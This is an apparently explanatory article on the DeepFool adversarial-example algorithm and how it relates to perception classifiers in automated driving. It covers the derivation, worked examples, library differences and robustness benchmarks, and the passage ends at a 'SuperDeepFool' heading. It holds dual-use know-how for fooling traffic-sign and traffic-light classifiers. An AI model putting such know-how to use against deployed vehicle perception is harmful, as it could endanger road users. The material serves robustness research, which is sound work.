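# DeepFool adversarial examples and the reliability of classifiers in driving perception

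## What is an adversarial example, and where do classifiers sit in a car's perception?

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes a classifier mislabel it. People often cannot tell the changed input from the original. DeepFool, an algorithm from 2015, computes changes that are close to the smallest that will work. Researchers use it both to attack classifiers and to measure their robustness, since a classifier that a tiny change can fool was already close to making a mistake.

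Driving is a common setting for this research because cars that steer or brake themselves depend on neural networks to interpret camera images. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) lists traffic-sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation and lidar perception among the tasks at risk. The risk to an actual car depends a good deal on where the classifier sits in the car's software and what the rest of the software does with the label it assigns.

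### From pixels to a label

A photograph of a stop sign, cropped to the sign and scaled to 32 by 32 pixels, is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. This list is a vector, x, or a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. A classifier is a function that takes such a vector and returns one score for each class. A network trained to recognize 43 kinds of German sign returns 43 raw scores, or logits, and the label is the class with the highest score.

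The softmax function turns logits into probabilities: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where zᵢ is the logit of class i. Suppose the network gives "stop" a logit of 9, "yield" a logit of 7 and each of the other 41 classes a logit of 0. Softmax then assigns about 88% to "stop", 12% to "yield" and less than half a percent to the other classes combined. The formula does not guarantee that predictions assigned 88% are correct 88% of the time.

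The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores, or logits, are equal. Our stop sign is on the "stop" side, where the top two scores differ by 2, and an attacker has to close that gap to change the label. The attacker can use the gradient to do this. The gradient is a list of 3,072 slopes, one for each pixel value, and each slope is the rate at which a score changes when that value rises slightly.

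The attacker adds a perturbation r to the image x, producing x + r. Whether r counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of r, the square root of the sum of all squared changes, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one pixel value. If each of the 3,072 values in the stop sign image moves up or down by 2, the L-infinity norm is 2 and the L2 norm is 2 × √3,072, or about 111. If a single value moves by 111 and the rest stay put, the L2 norm is about the same, but the L-infinity norm is 111. Hardly anyone would see the first change, but the second might show up as a coloured dot.

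A rough calculation shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose raising a pixel value by one level shifts the gap between "stop" and "yield" by 0.0005, upwards for some values and downwards for others. Changing one value across its whole range then moves the gap by only 0.13. But an attacker who has the gradient can change all 3,072 values by 2 levels, each in the direction that narrows the gap, for a total of about 3.1, more than the 2 required. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the gap by about 0.06. In real networks, the effect of each pixel value changes as the image changes, which is why DeepFool works in repeated steps.

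### What does not count as adversarial

Classifiers also make ordinary errors. A classifier may label a distant, blurred stop sign "yield" even though nobody has altered the image. Fog, rain and sensor noise, which engineers call natural corruptions, make such errors more frequent. The literature does not always separate these corruptions from adversarial methods. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists random Gaussian noise among the adversarial methods, though it notes that the noise is not optimised against the model.

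Measurements by Chen and colleagues are a good reason to distinguish random noise from optimised perturbations. They altered the image region around the car ahead in driving videos and measured the resulting error in the distance estimate of openpilot, a driver-assistance system from the company Comma.ai. Within 20 metres, the average error was 0.30 metres under random noise and 34.45 metres under Auto-PGD, an iterative attack that follows the gradient. In a second test, on stop-sign detection, noise did more harm than the attack. The detector's average precision was 70% under noise and 95% under Auto-PGD. Chen and colleagues attribute the attack's weakness to their single-class set-up, which seems plausible, but the result still shows that optimised perturbations are not more harmful than noise in every experiment.

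Inputs of an unknown class are a different problem. Softmax probabilities always add up to 100% over the classes that the network knows, so a network trained on German signs gives a German label to a Swedish sign with no German counterpart, even though none of its labels is correct. An input can also be both adversarial and of an unknown class. *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023) describes work by Sitawarin and colleagues, who altered logos and advertisements until a sign classifier classified them as traffic signs of the attackers' choice.

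### Kinds of attack

In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the classifier's parameters and gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the classifier's output, which may be a full set of scores or just the winning label. Labels alone can be enough for a successful attack. In 2017 Papernot and colleagues trained a substitute network on the labels that a target classifier returned for German traffic signs, and then attacked the substitute. Pavlitska and colleagues report that the resulting images also fooled the target.

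A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs one particular wrong label, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. An untargeted attack on the stop sign would succeed with either "yield" or "speed limit 80", but a car would act very differently on those two labels.

Digital attacks edit an image's pixel values after the camera has recorded them, while physical attacks alter the object itself. A physical change must still work after printing and at various distances, angles and light levels. The best-known physical attack used black and white stickers, which Eykholt and colleagues put on a stop sign in 2017, making a classifier label it a speed limit sign.

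Three other attacks often appear alongside DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel value by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss, the error measure that training minimises, giving x + ε · sign(∇L). Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of this kind and, after each one, brings the image back within the perturbation budget, the largest perturbation the test allows. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the perturbation's norm plus a weighted penalty that shrinks as the wrong class's logit overtakes all the others.

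FGSM and PGD test whether a perturbation within a fixed size limit can fool a classifier, whereas Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool estimate the smallest perturbation that would. Yan and Yin class DeepFool as white-box, iterative and untargeted in their overview of attacks, and list no physical version of it.

### From the camera to the brakes

In a car of conventional design, a chain of separate programs processes the image of a stop sign. The camera captures a frame of the whole street, and a detector draws a box around each relevant object in it. The software crops the box with the sign, resizes it and passes it to the classifier, which returns "stop". A tracker links this result with those from earlier frames, so that the sign remains one object over time. The planner combines it with the map and data about other road users and plans a stop at the line. The control software turns that plan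 into steering and braking commands.

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri argue in *Securing (Vision-Based) Autonomous Systems* that perception outputs reach planning and control with little or no human oversight, and that later stages can amplify a mistake. A tracker can also suppress a wrong label that lasts for only a frame or two.

Much of this chain still exists in Autoware, a current open-source driving system. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which covers version 2.0.0, describes how the system reads traffic lights. One program projects the lights' known positions from the map into the camera image as rough boxes, and a detection network then tightens the boxes. Separate classifiers for vehicle and pedestrian signals read the colours and arrows. Before the results reach the planner, other programs use lidar to mark lights hidden by an object, merge the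 results from several cameras and add any signals that the lights broadcast by radio.

The classifiers are small, standard image networks. Autoware reports test accuracies of 99.76% and 99.81% for the two available models on Japanese vehicle signals. These classifiers are about the closest thing in a current driving system to the kind of component DeepFool attacks in the laboratory.

By default, Autoware has no separate classification step for vehicles and pedestrians. Its main detector uses lidar data to output each object's position, shape and class together, and a tracker and a prediction module then use that output. The parts of Autoware's perception component do not include one for traffic signs, the most common subject of attack research.

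Other developers have merged more of the chain. Supercombo, the network inside openpilot, uses camera images to detect lane lines and vehicles ahead and to plan control outputs, according to Chen and colleagues. Tesla goes further. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that in October 2025 Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI software, contrasted its end-to-end network with rivals' separate modules for perception, planning and control.

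Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, falls somewhere in between. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs both explicit objects and learned features, which a decoder uses to generate the vehicle's path. This is the company's own account, with few technical details. Autoware's developers also plan a single driving network with no traffic-light detection step, but the modular, rule-based system remains the default in version 2.0.0, according to Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture*.

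Merging modules limits what a DeepFool result can show, because DeepFool needs class scores and a label to change. A network that outputs a path or a distance has no decision boundary between classes, so an attacker has to pick another goal, such as increasing the error in metres that Chen and colleagues measured. DeepFool findings therefore apply most directly to systems that still have a distinct classifier, and only indirectly to the rest.

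### The German sign benchmark

Much of the evidence comes from one public data set, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) of 2011. It holds more than 50,000 labelled images, from 15 × 15 to 250 × 250 pixels, in 43 classes. It is designed only for classification, with a companion set of 900 street scenes for detection, so a test on GTSRB assumes that a detector has already found the sign and cropped it correctly.

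GTSRB is an old benchmark on which a neural network surpassed human accuracy long ago, but it remains popular in attack research. Of the 19 attack studies that Pavlitska and colleagues tabulate, 13 use GTSRB, and none lists DeepFool as its method. The influential sign studies mostly tested stickers, shadows and other changes that could work on a street, and DeepFool doesn't produce changes of that kind.

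Researchers scale the GTSRB images to their network's input size, which affects the L2 norms they report. Changing every pixel value by two levels gives an L2 norm of 111 at 32 × 32 pixels and about 776 at 224 × 224. L2 figures from networks with different input sizes are therefore not comparable without a correction for size.

### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor checks, during operation, whether a classifier's output should be trusted. Autoware's traffic-light classifier contains a very simple one. If the brightness of the cropped image exceeds a threshold, 0.85 by default on a scale from 0 to 1, the software treats the light as backlit by the sun, replaces the label with "unknown" and sets the confidence to zero. A higher threshold restricts the check to harsher backlight, and a value of 1.0 switches it off.

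Monitors can also check later stages of the system. Waymo has a separate onboard layer that verifies the path the network has generated, so it checks the proposed action rather than the label. After an alarm, a system may discard one result or go as far as a minimal risk manoeuvre, a fallback such as a controlled stop. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0* lists dedicated software for this manoeuvre.

A brightness check would almost certainly miss an adversarial example, because raising some pixel values and lowering others by two levels out of 255 leaves the stop sign about as bright as it was. A monitor for such inputs has to measure something else. Some designs compare a batch of recent images with the training data, while others check each image by itself.

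## How does DeepFool find a small perturbation that changes the label?

DeepFool approximates the classifier near an image with a linear one. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the nearest point at which the label changes. The algorithm moves the image to that point, builds a new approximation there and repeats until the real classifier's label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) proposed the method in *DeepFool* because existing ones were either too slow for large data sets or too coarse to measure robustness. They presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2016.

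### Two classes and a straight boundary

A linear classifier with two classes needs only one score, f(x) = wᵀx + b, where wᵀx is the sum of the pixel values, each multiplied by its own weight, and b is a constant. The classifier gives one label where f is positive and the other where f is negative, so the decision boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0. This boundary is a straight line for an image with two pixel values, and a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a flat surface, for an image with 3,072.

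Adding a perturbation r changes the score by wᵀr. To reach the boundary, r has to satisfy wᵀr = −f(x), and a great many perturbations do. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality picks out the shortest. It states that |wᵀr| is at most ‖w‖ · ‖r‖, where the double bars stand for the L2 norm, and that the two sides are equal only when r is parallel to w. No perturbation shorter than |f(x)|/‖w‖ can therefore reach the boundary, and exactly one of that length does:

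r = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

This r runs from x to the boundary at a right angle.

For example, an image with two pixel values, a and b, might have the score f = 3a + 4b − 10. At the point (4, 2), the score is 12 + 8 − 10 = 10. The weight vector (3, 4) has length 5, so the boundary is 10/5 = 2 away. The formula gives r = −10 × (3, 4)/25 = (−1.2, −1.6), which moves the point to (2.8, 0.4), where the score is 8.4 + 1.6 − 10 = 0. Reaching the boundary by changing only b would take a move of 2.5, and changing only a would take 3.33.

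The distance from a point to the decision boundary depends on both the score and its slope. The functions 3a + 4b − 10 and 6a + 8b − 20 have the same boundary and give every point the same label, but their scores at (4, 2) are 10 and 20. Their weight vectors have lengths 5 and 10, so the distance is 2 in both cases. An attacker therefore has to divide the score by its slope, and with more than two classes this division can change which wrong label is reachable with the smallest perturbation.

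### The nearest class need not be the runner-up

With several classes, f_k is the score of class k, and every class other than the current label is a rival with its own boundary against that label. For each rival, DeepFool needs two quantities: the gap g_k, which is the current label's score minus the rival's, and the gradient difference v_k, which is the rival's gradient minus the current label's. The boundary with rival k is then at distance g_k/‖v_k‖. The algorithm takes the rival with the smallest distance, l, and the perturbation is

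r = g_l v_l / ‖v_l‖²

The minus sign has gone because v_l already points in the direction that closes the gap.

Suppose the runner-up's score is 1 point below the current label's, and the difference between their gradients has length 0.5. The boundary with the runner-up is then 1/0.5 = 2 away. A third class is 3 points behind the current label, but its gradient difference has length 3, so its boundary is only 3/3 = 1 away. DeepFool therefore moves towards the third class. An attack that targeted the runner-up would need a perturbation twice as long.

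The same arithmetic applies to the stop sign from the previous section, where "stop" led "yield" by 2 points and changing any of the 3,072 pixel values by one level shifted that gap by 0.0005. The gradient difference therefore has length 0.0005 × √3,072, or about 0.028, and the boundary with "yield" is at a distance of about 72. Reaching it takes a change of 1.3 levels out of 255 in every pixel value. The 41 other classes are 9 points behind "stop", so the boundary with one of them could be nearer only if its gradient difference were more than 4.5 times as long.

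For a linear classifier, the region of points labelled "stop" is a polyhedron, a shape with flat faces, and each face is part of the boundary with one rival class. Some rivals' hyperplanes may not touch the region, because another class always outscores "stop" before they do. But the nearest hyperplane always forms a face, because if the straight path to it crossed another rival's hyperplane first, that other hyperplane would be nearer. The formula therefore gives the exact minimal perturbation for any linear classifier, whatever the number of classes.

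### Curved boundaries

The scores of a neural network are not linear in the pixel values, but close to any given point they are approximately so. For two classes, f(x + r) is roughly f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀr, where ∇f(x) is the gradient at x. The gradient takes the place of the weight vector w, and the formula for the linear case becomes a single step:

x_{i+1} = x_i − f(x_i) ∇f(x_i) / ‖∇f(x_i)‖²

At the new point the gradient is different, so the algorithm computes it again and takes another step.

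The score f = a² + b² − 4 is a good test because its boundary is a circle of radius 2 around the origin. The nearest boundary point to (3, 0) is (2, 0), exactly 1 away. The starting score is 5 and the gradient is (6, 0), so the first step has length 5/6. The gradient has no b component, so b stays at 0 at every step.

| Steps taken | a | Score f | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
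| 1 | 2.16667 | 0.69444 | 0.16667 |
| 2 | 2.00641 | 0.02568 | 0.00641 |
| 3 | 2.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |

After three steps, the point is within a hundred-thousandth of the boundary, but the score is still positive, so the label has not changed. In exact arithmetic, it would not change even after a thousand steps, because this score curves upwards and every linear approximation lies below it. Where the approximation reaches zero, the true score is still slightly above zero.

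For this reason, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02 in their experiments. After three steps on the circle, the total perturbation is (−0.99999, 0). Multiplying it by 1.02 moves the input to a = 1.98, where the score is −0.08 and the label has changed. The scaled perturbation is 2% longer than the minimum.

Starting inside the circle gives the opposite result. At (1, 0) the score is −3 and the gradient is (2, 0), so the first step has length 1.5 and ends at (2.5, 0), well past the boundary. The label has changed, so the algorithm stops with a perturbation 50% longer than necessary. One more step would have brought the point back to (2.05, 0). DeepFool can therefore end just short of a curved boundary or some way beyond it, and it isn't guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

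### Newton's method

The numbers in the table are the successive estimates that Newton's method, which finds the roots of an equation, gives for the square root of 4 when it starts from 3. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out that two-class DeepFool is Newton's method applied to one equation, f(x) = 0, with many unknowns, the pixel values. Such a problem has infinitely many solutions, and each step goes to the nearest solution of the linearised equation. Numerical analysts knew this as the normal flow method long before DeepFool. It can also be seen as gradient descent in which the formula sets a new step size at each step.

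The link to Newton's method explains why DeepFool needs so few steps. Near a solution, Newton's method roughly squares the error at each step, apart from a constant factor, as the last column of the table shows. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed that fewer than three steps were enough to fool the networks they tested. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023), which presents an attack that builds on DeepFool, reports that DeepFool typically needed fewer than four steps in later tests on current image classifiers.

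Newton's method can also overshoot where the function is nearly flat. At (0.1, 0), close to the centre of the circle, the score is −3.99 and the gradient has length 0.2, so the first step has length 19.95. It ends more than 18 units outside the circle, although the boundary was only 1.9 away.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the two-class steps converge to the boundary under conditions that rule out such flat spots. Some boundary point must lie within a distance ε of the original image, and everywhere in that neighbourhood the gradient must be at least ζ long. β limits how fast the gradient may change between points. The steps converge if ε is less than (ζ/β)². For the start at (3, 0), ε is 1, ζ is 4 and β is 2, so the condition holds. The inequality is probably best treated as a rough guide, because ε is a length and (ζ/β)² is the square of a length, so rescaling the pixel values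 from 0–255 to 0–1 can change whether it holds. As the paper notes, the proposition guarantees only that the steps reach the boundary, not that the perturbation meets it at a right angle, which a minimal perturbation must do.

### The algorithm step by step

The version for several classes puts these parts together. Its inputs are an image x and a classifier with scores f_k.

1. Record the classifier's label for x as k₀. Set the current point x₀ to x and the total perturbation to zero.
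2. Compute the scores at the current point x_i. If the highest score no longer belongs to k₀, go to step 7.
3. For every rival class k, compute the gap g_k = f_{k₀}(x_i) − f_k(x_i) and the gradient difference v_k = ∇f_k(x_i) − ∇f_{k₀}(x_i).
4. Find the rival l with the smallest estimated distance g_k/‖v_k‖.
5. Compute the step r_i = g_l v_l/‖v_l‖² and add it to the total perturbation.
6. Set x_{i+1} = x_i + r_i and return to step 2.
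7. Multiply the total perturbation by 1.02, add it to the original image x and return the result.

Software implementations of DeepFool also limit the number of steps, usually to 50 or 100. If the label has not changed by then, the result is not an adversarial example, and careful researchers have to count it as a failure.

DeepFool has no perturbation budget, unlike the iterative version of FGSM in *Torchattacks* (2020), a paper on a library of attacks. The size of the perturbation comes from the calculation and differs from image to image. Each perturbation is also made for one image, unlike the universal perturbations that members of the DeepFool group later built from DeepFool steps.

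Step 2 compares the current label with the classifier's first label, not the true one. If the classifier already labels a stop sign "yield", DeepFool looks for a perturbation that changes "yield" to another label, which may well be "stop". The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a variant that stops as soon as the label differs from the true one, so an already misclassified image gets a perturbation of length zero. The average perturbation length over a whole test set therefore depends on which rule the software follows.

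The scores in step 2 should be logits rather than probabilities. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepFool as a linearisation of the class probabilities, and the decision boundary is the same for both, since softmax preserves the order of the scores. But softmax flattens out when a network is confident. If two logits differ by 10, the corresponding probabilities differ by 0.9999, and that difference at first shrinks by only about 0.00009 for each point the logit gap narrows. A linear approximation based on the probabilities would therefore require the gap to shrink by about 11,000 points instead of 10, making the first step more than a thousand times too large.

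### Where software applies the factor of 1.02

The 2015 algorithm tests the label without the factor, which it applies once, at the end. As written, it could finish on the circle from (3, 0) only through rounding errors. The published implementations handle this in different ways.

CleverHans, an attack library for the TensorFlow framework, keeps the factor of 1.02 outside the loop but adds 0.00001 to every score gap, so each step's target is very slightly beyond the boundary. In the circle example, the fourth step crosses the boundary by a few millionths and the loop ends. Multiplying the perturbation by 1.02 then gives it a final length of 1.02.

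A PyTorch version in a personal code repository, *deepfool.py*, applies the factor inside the loop. After each step it multiplies the total so far by 1.02, tests the label at the resulting point and computes the next step from there. It also lengthens each step by 0.0001. On the circle, this version crosses the boundary on its third step, with a final perturbation of length 1.0001. Every step is 2% too long, but each new step starts where the last one ended, so only the excess from the short final step remains.

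Both programs are called DeepFool and use the setting 0.02, but on this example one produces a perturbation 2% larger than the minimum and the other about 0.01% larger. The placement makes little difference when a step has already gone well past the boundary, as it did from inside the circle.

The size of the factor varies too. Foolbox, another attack library, uses 0.02 by default, while the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses 0.000001. At 0.000001, an image that has converged to the boundary ends up almost exactly on it, with its two highest logits nearly equal. Rounding the pixel values to whole levels, as most image formats do, could then restore the original label. Anyone who reports a test with DeepFool inputs should state the library and the factor used.

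The source code in the documentation of ARES, a library of attacks and defences, departs more seriously from the original. It still applies the factor after the loop, but it resets the smallest recorded distance before checking each new class. Each class is therefore recorded as the nearest, and the step goes towards the last class in the list, whatever its distance. Results from that code would tend to overstate the perturbation an attacker needs.

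The derivation also ignores the limits on pixel values. CleverHans clips the image to the permitted range after every step, but *deepfool.py* does not clip, so it can return pixel values that no camera could record.

### One gradient per class

Step 3 takes most of the computing time. One pass through the network gives all the scores, but each class needs a separate backward pass for its gradient. A full step therefore takes 43 gradients on GTSRB and 1,000 on ImageNet, a standard photograph collection with 1,000 classes. FGSM needs one gradient for the whole attack. The ARES version of DeepFool computes every gradient, and according to its documentation, the method is suitable only for tasks with few classes.

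Most libraries reduce computation by considering only the classes with the highest scores. CleverHans, Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and *deepfool.py* consider ten by default. In CleverHans and *deepfool.py*, the ten include the current label, so the search covers nine other classes. CleverHans chooses the classes again at every step, while *deepfool.py* keeps those it chose for the original image.

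According to the Foolbox documentation, a small number of candidates is usually sufficient and much faster. That is plausible, because a class with a very low score needs a very large gradient difference to have the nearest boundary. It isn't certain, though, as the example with gaps of 1 and 3 showed. On GTSRB, the default leaves 33 of the 43 classes unexamined, and if one of those has the nearest boundary, the software misses it. With 43 classes, it is practical to examine them all.

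Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed DeepFool on a 2015 laptop. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, it took 1.1 seconds per image. FGSM took 0.18 seconds, and an older optimisation method by Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds. With a graphics processor, DeepFool took 0.8 seconds for GoogLeNet, a much larger network trained on ImageNet.

Gradient counts are easier to compare than running times because they do not depend on the hardware. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report that DeepFool computes an average of 14 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and 23 on ImageNet. The ImageNet average rose to 34 for a network trained on adversarial examples. The Carlini-Wagner attack used 90,000 on the same CIFAR-10 network and about 83,000 on the standard ImageNet network. DeepFool can average 23 on ImageNet only by considering a short list of candidate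 classes, since a single step through all the classes would take 1,000 gradients.

DeepFool needs little computation, which made it practical for measuring robustness over whole test sets. For the same reason, an attacker with access to a sign classifier's parameters can run it without special equipment.

### Why the attacker cannot choose the wrong label

Step 4 selects the rival class only by the distance to its boundary, so a user cannot choose to turn a stop sign into "speed limit 80". The rival can change along the way because the algorithm recomputes all the distances at every step. The loop ends at any change of label, so the final label may be one that no step selected as the rival. ARES stops with an error message if a user asks for a targeted attack.

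DeepFool can be modified to target a rival class chosen in advance by always stepping towards that class's boundary. The perturbation is then longer whenever the chosen class is not the nearest. The stopping rule must also change, because the image may pass through a third class's region on the way. In the example with boundaries at distances 1 and 2, a path towards the farther class could cross into the nearer one first. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe a targeted variant of their own attack, but standard DeepFool is untargeted.

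### Other norms

The derivation so far measures perturbations by their L2 norm. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend it to the whole family of Lp norms, in which the size of r is the p-th root of the sum of all |r_j|^p. L2 is the case p = 2, and L-infinity is the limit as p grows without bound. Hölder's inequality now does the work of Cauchy-Schwarz. It states that |vᵀr| is at most ‖v‖_q · ‖r‖_p, where q = p/(p − 1). The distance to the boundary with rival k becomes g_k/‖v_k‖_q, and the step towards the nearest rival l has the components

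r_j = g_l |v_j|^(q−1) sign(v_j) / ‖v_l‖_q^q

where v_j is the j-th component of v_l. For p = 2, q is also 2 and the earlier formula returns. For L-infinity, q is 1 and the step is r = g_l sign(v_l)/‖v_l‖₁, where ‖v_l‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all the components. Every pixel value then changes by the same amount, and only the direction differs. That closely resembles FGSM, except that DeepFool calculates the size of the change while an FGSM user has to set it.

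In the limit as p approaches 1, the perturbation changes only the pixel value with the steepest slope. For the linear example f = 3a + 4b − 10 at (4, 2), the shortest perturbations in the three norms are as follows.

| Norm minimised | Perturbation | L1 norm | L2 norm | L-infinity norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0, −2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| L2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | 2.8 | 2 | 1.6 |
| L-infinity | (−1.43, −1.43) | 2.86 | 2.02 | 1.43 |

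All three end on the same boundary, and each has the smallest value in its own column.

The choice of norm can also change which class is nearest, and so which wrong label the same network gives the same image. Suppose one rival class is 1 point behind and its gradient difference has a single non-zero component, equal to 1. A second rival is 2 points behind, with a gradient difference of 0.1 in each of 100 components. Both gradient differences have an L2 norm of 1, so the first rival is nearer in L2, at distance 1 against 2. For L-infinity, the score gap is divided by the sum of the absolute components, which is 1 for the first rival and 10 for the second, so the second is nearer, at 0.2 against 1.

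The norm used in DeepFool varies by library. CleverHans implements only the L2 version, Foolbox offers L2 and L-infinity as separate attacks, and ARES uses L-infinity unless the user changes it. So a statement that a classifier withstood DeepFool is incomplete without the norm.

### Average robustness

DeepFool gives one perturbation for each image. To describe a classifier with a single number, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define its average robustness over a test set D:

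ρ̂(f) = (1/|D|) Σ ‖r̂(x)‖₂ / ‖x‖₂

Here r̂(x) is the perturbation that DeepFool finds for image x, and |D| is the number of images in the sum. A value of 0.01 means that the perturbation that changes the label is on average 1% as long as the image vector. The values in the 2015 paper range from about 0.002 to 0.2. For the L-infinity version, the paper replaces both L2 norms with L-infinity norms.

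Dividing by ‖x‖ largely removes the effect of image size. Suppose every pixel value of the stop sign is 128. At 32 × 32 pixels, the image has an L2 norm of about 7,090. Changing each value by 1.3 levels gives a perturbation of length 72, so the ratio is 0.01. At 224 × 224 pixels, the same change to each value gives a perturbation seven times as long, but the image's norm is also seven times as large, so the ratio stays the same.

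Dividing by ‖x‖ makes darker images score as more robust, because the norm of an image grows with its brightness. If the pixel values were all 64 and the same perturbation changed the label, the ratio would be 0.02, and the darker image would count as twice as robust. The ratio also changes if the software subtracts the average colour from each image before classification, as many networks require. Two studies are therefore comparable only if they compute ‖x‖ from the same kind of pixel values.

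The perturbation r̂(x) that DeepFool finds may not be the shortest one that changes the label, so average robustness tends to be an overestimate. Because it is a mean, it also doesn't show how robustness varies between signs. For example, if one classifier's label changes at a ratio of 0.01 for every sign, and another's changes at 0.019 for half the signs and 0.001 for the other half, both have the same average robustness, but the second is far easier to fool on half the signs.

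## How close does DeepFool come to the smallest possible perturbation?

DeepFool finds the smallest possible perturbation for a linear classifier, but usually a longer one for a neural network. The gap varies by network. Later studies found that DeepFool's perturbations were about 25% longer than the minimum on a small traffic-sign classifier, and about three times as long as those of newer attacks on some larger image classifiers.

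### Why a greedy method can end at the wrong point

DeepFool is a greedy method, in that each step starts from the current point and doesn't account for how far that point already is from the original image. This didn't make the perturbation larger on the circle in the previous section, because every gradient along the way pointed in the same direction. On an ellipse, the gradient changes direction along the way, so the total perturbation can be larger than the smallest possible one.

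The score f = a² + 4b² − 4 is zero on an ellipse 4 units wide and 2 units high. At (3, 1) the score is 9 and the gradient is (6, 8), so the first step is −9 × (6, 8)/100 = (−0.54, −0.72). Later steps use the same rule.

| Steps taken | a | b | Score f | Distance from (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.460 | 0.280 | 2.365 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 2.062 | 0.099 | 0.290 | 1.301 |
| 3 | 1.994 | 0.086 | 0.005 | 1.359 |
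| 4 | 1.993 | 0.085 | 0.000002 | 1.361 |

The nearest boundary point to (3, 1) is (1.906, 0.303), at a distance of 1.297. DeepFool's perturbation is about 5% longer than that, and about 7% longer once multiplied by 1.02.

The column for b shows that the excess arises because DeepFool crosses the boundary at too low a value of b. At the nearest boundary point b is 0.303, but the first step already lowers it to 0.280. Every later step lowers it further, because the score still falls as b falls, and DeepFool has no step that moves b back up.

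### The right-angle condition

A minimal perturbation has to end on the decision boundary and meet it at a right angle. If it met the boundary at a slant, moving its end point slightly along the boundary could bring that point closer to the original image, which would make the perturbation shorter. *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) proves the right-angle condition for images near the boundary of a smooth classifier whose gradient is never zero on the boundary.

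The gradient is always perpendicular to the boundary, so we can check the condition by comparing the directions of the gradient and the perturbation. At (1.906, 0.303), the gradient is (3.81, 2.43) and the perturbation is (−1.094, −0.697), so the two are parallel. At DeepFool's end point, the gradient is (3.99, 0.68) and the perturbation is (−1.007, −0.915), and the angle between their lines is about 32 degrees.

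Checking whether a perturbation meets the boundary at a right angle can show that it is too long, but not that it is minimal. For example, if the boundary is the circle of radius 2, a straight path from (3, 0) through the centre to (−2, 0) meets it at a right angle but is five times as long as the shortest path.

### The comparison of 2015

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that DeepFool was greedy and might miss the smallest perturbation, but they argued from experiments that its perturbations were close to minimal. Nobody knew the true minimum for their networks, so they compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the optimisation method of Szegedy and colleagues.

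The comparison covers six networks, two each for MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the average robustness measured by each method, with the time per image in brackets. The ImageNet times are from a graphics processor and the others from a laptop.

| Network | Data | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20 (0.11 s) | 1.0 (0.02 s) | 0.25 (over 4 s) |
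| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11 (0.05 s) | 0.39 (0.01 s) | 0.12 (over 2 s) |
| Network in Network | CIFAR-10 | 0.023 (1.1 s) | 0.12 (0.18 s) | 0.024 (over 50 s) |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 (0.22 s) | 0.13 (0.05 s) | 0.039 (over 7 s) |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027 (0.51 s) | 0.035 (0.05 s) | not tested |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019 (0.80 s) | 0.047 (0.08 s) | not tested |

DeepFool found slightly shorter perturbations than the optimisation method did, and it was at least 30 times faster. FGSM's perturbations were about 3.5 to 5 times as long as DeepFool's on the smaller images and 13 to 25 times as long on ImageNet.

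Part of the gap between the average perturbation sizes of DeepFool and FGSM comes from how the experiment was set up. For each network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose the smallest FGSM step size that made it misclassify 90% of the images. Suppose ten images need step sizes of 1 to 10, one for each whole number. If each image received only the step it needed, the average would be 5.5. Fooling nine of the ten with a single step size requires a step of 9, which is then applied to every image, including the one that needed only 1. DeepFool fits the size to each image, so its average doesn't measure the same thing as FGSM's.

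The choice of norm also favoured DeepFool. FGSM's equal changes to all pixel values are efficient in L-infinity but inefficient in L2. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues repeated the test in L-infinity on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, still applying the 90% rule, FGSM's perturbations were only about two to three times as large as DeepFool's.

The 2015 paper also shows why the accuracy of the estimate matters. In one experiment, the CIFAR-10 Network in Network was trained further on FGSM examples, and its robustness was measured with both methods. FGSM showed a larger benefit from the training than DeepFool did, and it missed a loss of robustness after the first extra pass through the data. The paper argues that an inaccurate attack can lead to wrong conclusions about a network. The same argument applies to DeepFool if other attacks find much shorter perturbations.

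### SuperDeepFool

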